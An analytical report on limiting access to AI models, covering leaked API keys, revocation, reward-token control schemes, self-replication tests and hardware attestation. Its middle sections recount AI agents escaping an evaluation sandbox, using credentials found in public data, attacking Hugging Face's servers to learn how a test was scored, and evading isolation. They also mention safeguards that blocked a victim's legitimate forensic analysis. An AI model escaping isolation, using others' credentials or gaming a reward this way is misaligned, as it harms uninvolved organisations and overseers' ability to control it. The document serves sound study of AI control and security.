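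The group could send requests to Mythos Preview and read the answers, but no report suggests that it obtained the weights. Bloomberg's source said that the members used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and that they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has publicly confirmed the claim about the other models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment, according to Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*. But the vendor's environment gave access to the model, so a group could use the model Anthropic was trying to withhold without leaving that environment.

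It is unclear when the access ended. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, described it as continuing, based on Bloomberg's reporting. According to the news site VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed in late April whether it had revoked the access or worked out exactly how the group got it. In June, O'Brien (2026), in *China may have accessed Mythos*, wrote that the group had reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut off the group.

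Bloomberg published on 21 April, two weeks after 7 April. Anthropic's own monitoring may have found the group at about that time, or Anthropic may have learned of it from a journalist. Refusal worked without outside help only in the first case. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The later report that a few contractors had misused an API key to reach Mythos Preview, without taking weights, may concern the same episode.

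On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not mention the April breach.

Within days, a more serious suspicion emerged about the newer Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the White House had imposed the June export controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used the model. The report relies on one unnamed source. The White House did not confirm it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that officials had not mentioned China in their discussions of the controls.

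### More partners, more places to lose a key

The credentials in the April breach came from a contractor that Anthropic used to evaluate its models, and none of the reports attributes the breach to a Glasswing partner. A list of approved customers therefore understates the number of organisations that can lose a credential, because the people who test, resell or support a model also need access.

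David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". A rough calculation, using invented figures for individual risk, supports him by showing how small risks add up across many people. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing a credential or misusing it, the chance of at least one failure in the year is about 18%. With four times as many organisations, and so perhaps 8,000 people, it rises to 55%. If the risk per person is one in 1,000, the chance is 86% even with the original 2,000 people.

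Lindner went further and inferred that China must already have had the model if a random forum could get it. That is a guess, because the forum had a member who worked for the right contractor, and one group getting in does not establish that another did. The forum's access should still make people less confident that nobody else got in.

Anthropic's programme is supposed to grow. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, because everyone's software has flaws, but a tier that large would hardly restrict access. Its longer-term plan was to develop safeguards strong enough for general release, and its first attempt was Fable 5, released a week after the June expansion. Keys to such a model matter less, because a stranger who steals one gets only what the public can already buy.

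### Keys exposed in public code

Most keys leak without any intrusion, when programmers write a key into their code while testing something and then publish the code. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting such mistakes. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in the code that people published during 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. They included about 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer.

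The AI total overstates the leaks that involve hosted models because it includes search engines, databases and other services that programmers connect to a model. GitGuardian found that leaks of keys for these services were growing much faster than leaks of keys for the main model developers. A thief may also not have obtained an exposed key, and the key may no longer work.

Many leaked credentials do still work, however. In 2022, GitGuardian collected exposed credentials for services of every kind and confirmed that they were valid. When it retested them in January 2025, nearly 70% still worked, and a year later over 64% did. So fewer than one in ten of those still valid in January 2025 stopped working over the next twelve months. All of them were in public view, and anyone with the authority to cancel one could have done so with almost no effort.

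People lose track of their keys. GitGuardian examined data that attackers had harvested in 2025 from 6,943 computers used for writing and building software. It found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. The owner of such a key can cancel it centrally, which disables every copy at once. But canceling it also stops any program that legitimately relies on it, which gives a busy company a reason to delay.

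AI coding tools have added to these leaks. Across 2025, code that programmers wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, although by December its rate had fallen to that of code written by people alone. GitHub now blocks many common types of key before they become public, but keys from new AI companies are more likely to get through because its filters take time to cover them.

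OpenRouter, whose keys showed the fastest growth in GitGuardian's count, is a gateway that lets a customer use many developers' models with a single key. If that key leaks, the gateway can cancel it, but the developers whose models the thief is using did not issue it and may not know which of the gateway's customers is behind a request. To stop the thief, a developer must either ask the gateway to act or cut off all the gateway's customers.

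### Stolen and resold accounts

People buy and sell this kind of access. In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content with the OpenAI models it hosts. It sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia that December, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the network took credentials customers had left exposed in public, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and resold the access to people who made, among other things, nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

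Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys by itself, but it needed a court to act against the business, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. This division of labour is reasonable, since a company that only cancels keys leaves the thieves free to find new ones. But Microsoft did not sue until five months after the discovery, and did not name anyone until seven months after it. The defendants were also in four jurisdictions where a civil judgment from Virginia may have little effect.

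Resellers also serve countries where a developer refuses to sell. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese AI companies had been reaching Claude through commercial resellers, largely for distillation, and that one reseller had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Cancelling accounts one at a time achieves little against a reseller of that size, so the developer has to recognise the accounts as a group. Identity checks are more useful here than against a leaked key, because they make every new account harder to open.

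Regional bans may also reduce the need for what they withhold, as Egan and Heim feared would happen with cloud services. Free Malaysia Today credits the absence of OpenAI's products from China with spurring the growth of Chinese models such as Alibaba's and Baidu's.

### How far revocation limits the damage

The argument for accounts and keys is that a mistake with them need not be permanent. If a thief steals a key and can send at most *r* requests a day, and the developer cancels the key after *t* days, the thief gets at most *r × t* answers. At 10,000 requests a day, that comes to 140,000 answers in two weeks. The developer can reduce *r* by setting limits in advance and *t* by watching for unusual use. It can do neither with stolen weights. If the developer has logs, it can also find out what the thief asked and warn the people affected.

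The weak point is *t*, because at the same rate a key that goes unnoticed for four years yields 14.6 million answers. GitGuardian's retests suggest that four years is not unusual for neglected keys. A developer presumably watches a restricted model far more closely than a small company watches its old code, but the forum group still apparently had Mythos Preview for two weeks, even though its developer considered the model dangerous. Screening for harmful requests does little to reveal an intruder whose requests are harmless. To find one, the vendor or the developer has to compare the people who are using the model with the people who should be.

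Revoking access also doesn't take back the answers a model has already given. How much this matters depends on what the model can do before access is revoked. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and by early June Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. A hostile group with the same access for two weeks might have collected unknown flaws that it could exploit until somebody fixed the software. By all accounts the group in this case did not do this, but that was its own choice and not a result of the control.

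Cutting off too many people also has a downside. The five senators argue that if customers can lose American models suddenly and without explanation, they will plan around the risk, and some will adopt Chinese models instead. They report that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A single share price is weak evidence of what customers will do, but the incentive the senators describe is plausible and is a reason to prefer controls that can remove one user without disrupting the rest.

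Developers can also issue credentials that expire after a short time, such as an hour, unless the system renews them. A leaked credential of this kind stops working even if nobody notices the leak, whereas an ordinary key works until someone disables it. Expiry would have disabled most of the leaked credentials GitGuardian found in 2022 long ago. It does much less against someone like the contractor's employee, who is allowed to log in again the next morning and get a new credential.

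## AI agents that look for resources on their own

A server that accepts a valid key from a thief will also accept it from an AI agent that came across the key while working. Here the AI system itself needs the resource, and its need can be operational or motivational. An operational need is for anything the system cannot run or act without, such as chips, weights, a network connection or an account. A motivational need is for anything that its goals lead it to seek and that only someone else can provide.

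Cutting off an AI's electricity stops it whatever its goals are, but withholding something it wants leaves it running with all its abilities. Withholding works only if the AI expects to get more by cooperating than by trying something else.

### Cryptographic reward tokens

The best-known proposal for creating a motivational need comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers how people might control machines far more intelligent than themselves. One option is to arrange an AI's circumstances so that serving its operators is the best way for it to reach its own goals. Bostrom suggests building an AI that places ultimate value on receiving "cryptographic reward tokens", which would work roughly as follows:

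1. Before building the AI, the developers generate a set of secret numbers, each of which is the key to a cipher.
2. They build the ciphers into the AI's goals, so that it can recognise a genuine key but cannot work one out.
3. They store the keys somewhere secure, where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them.
4. As long as the AI cooperates, they hand over keys at a steady rate.

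The cryptography is meant to protect the premise of Sole supply. If an AI's reward were just a number in a computer's memory, a capable AI might take over the memory and set the number itself. It could not forge a token, because finding a cipher's key without help is practically impossible, even though checking a key is easy. The developers can also destroy the store, which is meant to secure the premise of Refusal.

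An inequality, which is not in the book, shows what the scheme requires. Let *C* be the value to the AI of the tokens it would earn by cooperating, and *p* the probability it assigns to receiving them. Let *S* be the value to the AI of the whole store, and *q* the probability it assigns to seizing the store intact. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the AI does better by cooperating only when *p × C > q × S*. Suppose cooperation would earn 100 tokens, the store holds 1,000, and the AI is 90% sure of receiving its tokens. If it values every token equally, it cooperates as long as it puts its chance of a successful theft below 9%. If it values 1,000 tokens only twice as much as 100, the threshold rises to 45%, so an AI that places little value on extra tokens is much safer to bargain with.

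Bostrom himself raises objections. The AI may not trust people to keep their promises, which lowers *p*. If it is 50% confident that they will, the 9% threshold in the example falls to 5%. The operators also have to judge whether the AI's work is in their interest, or they will reward work that only looks good. *q* presumably rises as the AI becomes more capable. Bostrom counts incentives among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, and he calls such methods temporary and auxiliary at best.

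The scheme also assumes that developers can give an AI one exact goal. They cannot do this reliably with current models, whose behaviour comes from training on enormous numbers of examples. A goal defined by ciphers is precise, and so easier to specify than human values, but that doesn't help much without a way to install it. The goal also might not last. Like a trained refusal, it would be part of the model, and anyone who had the weights could train the model to pursue a different goal.

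### What an agent finds around it

An AI's operational need depends on its surroundings, though not on its goals. A model that only answers questions cannot use a password in someone's files, but an agent that writes software can often open those files and use what it finds.

An agent searching on its own can find what it needs for a particular task much more easily than what it needs to run. Running a large model takes its weights and dozens of specialised chips, which are rarely freely available. Reading a restricted file or using a website may take only a credential, which can be a short string of characters, and many of these can be found on the internet. An agent may therefore depend completely on its developer for servers but very little for credentials.

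### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents tested both kinds of dependence in July 2026, when they escaped a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. The sandbox was an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI was using it to run ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the escape and attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public, took part with reduced safeguards.

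In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 to 13 | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and take private data and source code |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
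| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face found the attack on its servers without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. Hugging Face recognised the intruder as an autonomous AI system but did not know which model it used. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

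OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the later technical report, the team noticed this activity on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it was inside OpenAI's own network. The 956 secrets were also OpenAI's, and OpenAI says the agents' actions against its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure.

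Relying on the developer as the only source failed badly for credentials. OpenAI had not given the agents any Hugging Face accounts, but people had left working credentials in public, and hundreds of agents used what one agent found. When agents share their discoveries this way, a credential is out of reach only if none of them finds it. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

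The incident is also relevant to motivational need, because the agents wanted a passing score, which only OpenAI could give them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In the terms of the inequality above, honest work on an impossible task had an expected reward of zero, so almost any alternative with some chance of success was worth more. The agents had also misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

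This is weak evidence against Bostrom's proposal, since OpenAI did not design the score as a means of control and did not steadily reward the agents for good conduct. It does show that an AI trained to seek a reward may harm uninvolved people to get it. Some agents, however, read the others' messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

### Whether any weights left OpenAI's servers

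OpenAI's technical report does not describe any copy of a model's weights leaving OpenAI's servers. It lists stolen credentials, code and data in some detail, and the largest file whose size it gives is a 731-megabyte private dataset that the agents downloaded. The published weights of Kimi K3 are about 2,000 times larger. The report also describes the agents throughout as running in OpenAI's own evaluations, even when they were controlling other companies' machines. The 41 servers at Hugging Face processed datasets and presumably lacked the accelerators a large model needs.

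However, the report does not state that no weights left. A commentary published before it, *…but have the weights left the server?*, argued that after any such escape OpenAI should have to show independent experts that no weights had left. Its author thought a hidden copy unlikely but objected to treating the matter as closed without proof. The demand is reasonable, because a copy running elsewhere might go unnoticed.

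The outside investigation doesn't settle the question. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but they did not investigate the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, when the agents had the most access to its infrastructure. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike.

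*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI found cases in which agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI announced this on 25 September, a month after publishing its technical report, so in August it did not yet know about all the data that had left.

Public evidence indicates that the agents no longer needed OpenAI for credentials but probably still needed it for hosting. They could use other people's accounts and servers, but there is no sign that they could run anywhere except on OpenAI's chips. OpenAI could therefore still stop them, although it did not do so until 19 July.

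### What ended the attack

Hugging Face itself did much to end the attack on its systems. It fixed the flaws the agents had used, removed the agents from its machines, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Revoking credentials works against an AI agent just as it does against a person, but someone must first know which credentials to revoke.

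The agents' dependence on OpenAI's servers may also have helped end the attack, though not because anyone at OpenAI had decided to stop it. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then. Other agents kept working inside OpenAI's network for another week.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials for it. But it restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. The staff who led the July response did not know how extensively the agents were communicating.

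Even on 19 July, action lagged detection by about five and a half hours. The alert came at 12:03 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the agents began reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37. That is a fairly quick response by human standards, but the agents had gone from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

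OpenAI then withdrew what the research model needed to run. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version from the family it had reported shut down. The delay suggests that even a developer may not immediately know everywhere its model is running.

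Two members of the US House of Representatives have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some developers to ensure that they can slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI already had that ability in July, at least for the runs it knew about, but it lacked an alarm that people acted on. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

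Controls on hosted models also hindered the victim. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, the requests were blocked by safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off the equivalent safeguards for the agents carrying out the attack. Hugging Face did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

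### How often agents use what they find

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack on Hugging Face the most severe activity of its kind by OpenAI's models to date, but it was not the only case. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic checked its own records and found that several Claude models had broken out of supposedly sealed environments and into three organisations, as early as April 2026.

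Cases like these do not reveal how often an agent will take a resource it has come across. Anthropic measured this by deliberately weakening a sandbox and counting the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
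| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos 5.2 is less than a twelfth of the rate for Mythos 5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much. Improvements this large within a few months suggest that training can greatly reduce the behaviour. But a rate of 3.1% would still produce about 310 cases in 10,000 such scenarios, and OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. A developer that runs that many agents can't rely on their restraint alone and also has to keep credentials out of their reach.

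The percentages also apply only to Anthropic's scenarios. A real workplace may have more or fewer weaknesses for an agent to exploit than a sandbox built to include them. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The July agents were therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave in a finished product, but a better one to what they may do inside a laboratory, where developers routinely remove safeguards to measure abilities.

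### Tests of self-replication

An AI that could obtain its own computing power and run a copy of itself there would no longer have an operational need for its developer. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests for this called RepliBench. It divided self-replication into four abilities:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
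- copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems
- getting a copy running on other machines
- keeping it running there for a long time

The institute gave 86 tasks in 20 groups to five leading models of the day. It counted a task as passed if at least one of a model's ten attempts succeeded. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 counting only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

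Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts overstates its reliability. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. This measure is appropriate if failures have no consequences, but it overstates the model's chances if the first failure alerts somebody. Self-replication also requires several steps in a row. A model with an independent 50% chance at each of the four abilities would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

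In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, up from about 5% for the best models of 2023. It had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The two models are now at least a year old, so current ones can probably do more.

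The July incident adds evidence from real systems, which the institute's simplified tests could not. OpenAI's agents obtained real credentials, kept control of other companies' machines for days and evaded the isolation OpenAI had built around them. Self-replication would require these abilities, among other things. But there is no public evidence that the agents copied their weights or ran a model on anyone else's chips. They were also trying to get a passing score, with no apparent aim of surviving, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could have replicated if they had tried.

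One success in a test environment is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have had too few attempts, poor tools or a badly designed task. Tests may also miss what agents can do in groups. RepliBench tested models individually, while METR found that the July agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

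## Checking what a computer is running before trusting it

Attestation lets a server check the machine that contacts it, which an API key alone does not allow. The machine sends a signed statement about its hardware and the software it has loaded, and the holder of a secret uses that statement to decide whether to release the secret to the machine. The secret may be the key to a file of encrypted weights, in which case the holder is the model developer. The statement is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, so the developer also depends on the company that designed the chip.

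### From a key in the chip to a decision

Attestation uses two tools from cryptography. One is the digital signature, which is made with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The other is the hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can realistically produce two files with the same hash. A common kind of hash has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. The hash of a program serves as its measurement.

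Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a general architecture for attestation, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published. A typical case has six steps:

1. *The manufacturer installs a private key.* The chip's owner should never be able to read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. *The machine measures its software.* When it starts, code that nobody can easily alter hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.
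3. *The verifier sends a challenge.* This is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. *The chip replies.* It signs the measurements and the random number together.
5. *The verifier checks the reply.* The signature and certificate must be valid, the random number must match, and the measurements must be on a list of approved ones.
6. *The holder decides.* It releases the secret or refuses.

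The random number shows that the chip signed its reply after the challenge went out, so a reply saved from earlier fails. The verifier and the holder are often different organisations. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to divide the work. In the passport model, the machine gets a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. A saved result still works if the verifier goes offline, though it may be out of date. In the background-check model, the holder forwards the machine's evidence to the verifier.

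### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the software that controls the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties. Isolation matters because attestation would not protect a secret for long if the machine's administrator could read it from memory. Mobile devices use TEEs for biometric authentication, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example.

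In a data centre, software called a hypervisor divides each server among several customers and can normally read all their memory. Two server processor features, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, encrypt a customer's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

Most of a large model's computation runs on accelerators, so the protection has to cover them as well. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA fuses keys into its H100 chip at manufacture, and the chip starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature and produces attestation reports that a TEE on the main processor can check. In April 2026, Ansari still described the protection as limited to one accelerator at a time, which would have ruled out the largest models. But by June, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had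 run it across eight newer NVIDIA chips, with encrypted traffic between them. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, extends it to a full rack of 72 accelerators. NVIDIA's partners were to begin offering the system in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

The protection reduces speed only a little when engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same machine with it on and off, and found that models ran about 1 to 3% slower with it on. Training on all eight chips was 10 to 13% slower, a loss of roughly one chip's work, because the chips had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchanged. Badly configured software ran 30 to 40% slower. In a simplified test, the protection made one step of a model take 2.4 times as long when the software sent its 181 commands to the chip separately,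 because each command was slightly delayed. When the software sent them as one bundle, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection withstands an attack.

### Releasing a key to an approved machine

Suppose a bank wants to run a closed model in its own data centre so that its customers' records never leave the building. The developer is willing to sell, but doesn't want the bank, or anyone who breaks into the bank's systems, to obtain the weights. NVIDIA describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for a model provider in this position, and has published a design to prevent it. Companies including Dell already use the design in some form.

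The developer and its partners first prepare a software image, which contains the operating system, the drivers and the program that runs the model. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the image has remote login and administrator command-line access turned off. Someone must register the image's hash before the key service will release a real key. The developer then encrypts the weights and sends them to the bank. The bank can copy the encrypted file but cannot run the model from it.

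When the bank starts the machine, the processor and the accelerators produce their signed reports. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier gets back for an accelerator, such as whether a certificate is good or revoked, whether the random numbers match, and whether reference measurements were available. If every check passes, the key service sends the decryption key into the protected memory, where the machine unlocks the weights and starts answering requests. If a bank employee has rebuilt the image with remote login switched on, its hash no longer matches the registered one, and the key service does not send the key.

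With encryption, the developer withholds a short key instead of the weights themselves, and Sole supply depends entirely on the TEE. If the key or the unlocked weights leave the protected memory, the developer is in the same position as after any other theft of weights. Refusing to release the key works mainly at start-up. NVIDIA's template keeps the unlocked model in temporary memory, so the machine presumably needs the key again after each restart. Between restarts, the developer cannot stop the model just by withholding the key.

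### What the proof leaves open

A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software and signed its report after the verifier asked. But Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have taken its measurements long before signing them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards. If an intruder takes over approved software while it is running, the measurement from start-up stays the same. *EnclaveX* (2026), an academic design, adds a component that measures individual applications at run time, and it releases decryption keys only under a policy that lists the allowed measurements.

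The check also does not establish who is asking for the key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to admit laptops to its network but wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. A model developer likewise needs a list of its customers' machines or some other proof of identity. Otherwise, it may release its key to a stranger who has the right chip and software.

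Attestation also doesn't show what anyone does with the model's answers. In NVIDIA's design, the customer controls the inputs, the outputs and the collection of usage data. This protects the bank's records, but the developer loses much of the oversight it has when it hosts the model itself. The developer can build its classifiers into the approved software, so that removing them would change the hash. But it can't look for patterns of misuse unless the customer agrees to share data.

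A hash identifies software but doesn't measure its quality, so if the approved image has an undiscovered flaw, every machine that runs it will still pass attestation. Attesting OpenAI's servers in July 2026 would have revealed little about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the agents started out in software that OpenAI had chosen and launched itself.

Genuine, working chips can also fail attestation. Some of NVIDIA's H100-generation chips permanently switch off faulty memory channels and keep working normally. This repair changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that older versions of its driver did not recognise the change, so these chips could fail the check. If a developer treats every failure as an attack, it will cut off some honest customers, but making exceptions too readily weakens the control.

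### Dependence on the chip designer

Every check on the accelerators in the bank example ultimately depends on NVIDIA. For one component of its racks, NVIDIA describes a chain in which its root certificate authenticates an intermediate certificate, which authenticates each factory's certificate, which authenticates the device's key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that if someone compromises the process of installing keys, attackers can forge evidence. The model developer has no practical way to check a factory's security for itself.

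NVIDIA remains involved in checking its chips after it sells them. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the accelerator. NVIDIA's service compares each chip's report with "golden measurements" that NVIDIA supplies. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the company also runs a live service that reports whether a device's identity certificate is still valid. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate, the chip could keep computing, but it would lose access to any secret whose holder required a valid certificate.

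NVIDIA is therefore a second holder, and a government with authority over NVIDIA could become a third. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed that a government may use such authority at a few hours' notice. A developer can reduce this dependence somewhat by keeping local copies of the verification data, which NVIDIA's template allows, or by trusting a list of individual devices, but it still has to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for a different purpose, likewise says that the strength of the evidence depends partly on trust in the hardware vendor.

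A TEE may still be worth using, because it lets the developer trust a few chip designers, whose products many outside researchers examine, instead of every administrator at every company that runs its model. The disadvantage is that one serious mistake by a designer affects all its customers at once.

### Checking how a model was trained

Some researchers want to use attestation so that a regulator or a rival state can check what an AI developer does with its chips without having to trust the developer's word. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this, drawing on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. A chip could count its own operations and sign the total. A TEE could confirm that a developer ran a certain safety test, or avoided certain training data,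 without revealing the model. Chips could also identify one another before exchanging data, which would show how many were working together.

One chip's operation count reveals very little about the size of a training run that uses a whole cluster. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a run of that length needs about 2,900 chips to reach the threshold. A verifier would need signed counts from all of them and a reliable list of which chips took part. O'Gara and colleagues add that the list has to change as chips fail and engineers replace them, and that it is harder to draw up when training is spread over several sites.

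O'Gara and colleagues list open research questions for each of these methods, including how to make TEEs work for this purpose across many machines, but they do not rate how ready the methods are. Ansari rates the methods' readiness on a four-point scale. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

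| What the verifier wants to know | Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a job is AI training | Classify it by power use, network traffic and chip activity | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| How much computation took place | Chips count their own operations | Requires R&D |
| Whether a developer ran a given test or used given data | A TEE attests to the workload | Requires R&D |
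| Whether a model came from the declared training run | The developer saves snapshots, and the verifier repeats parts of the run | Requires R&D |
| Whether a cluster stays below a permitted size | Chips limit their own connections | Speculative |
| What equipment is in the building | Inspectors visit | Currently deployable |

The ratings reflect published work up to early 2026, and the rating for TEEs is based partly on a one-accelerator limit that no longer applies. But eight chips in one machine are still far fewer than the thousands in a large training run, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. The high rating for classifying jobs also calls for caution. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work.

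Estimates of the time needed differ. Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years: 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter themselves, and four more years before they are common enough to matter. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. The estimates may differ partly because the methods do. Harack and colleagues would install separate, narrow-purpose verification equipment in data centres, which avoids waiting for new chips to replace old ones. O'Gara and colleagues also favour methods that work with existing chips, because the number of chips without the new features grows every year.

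### When the machine's owner is the adversary

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have published attacks that undermine this kind of trusted hardware when the attacker has physical access to the server. Intel and AMD responded that these products are not designed to resist such physical attacks, and neither promised a fix for machines already in use.

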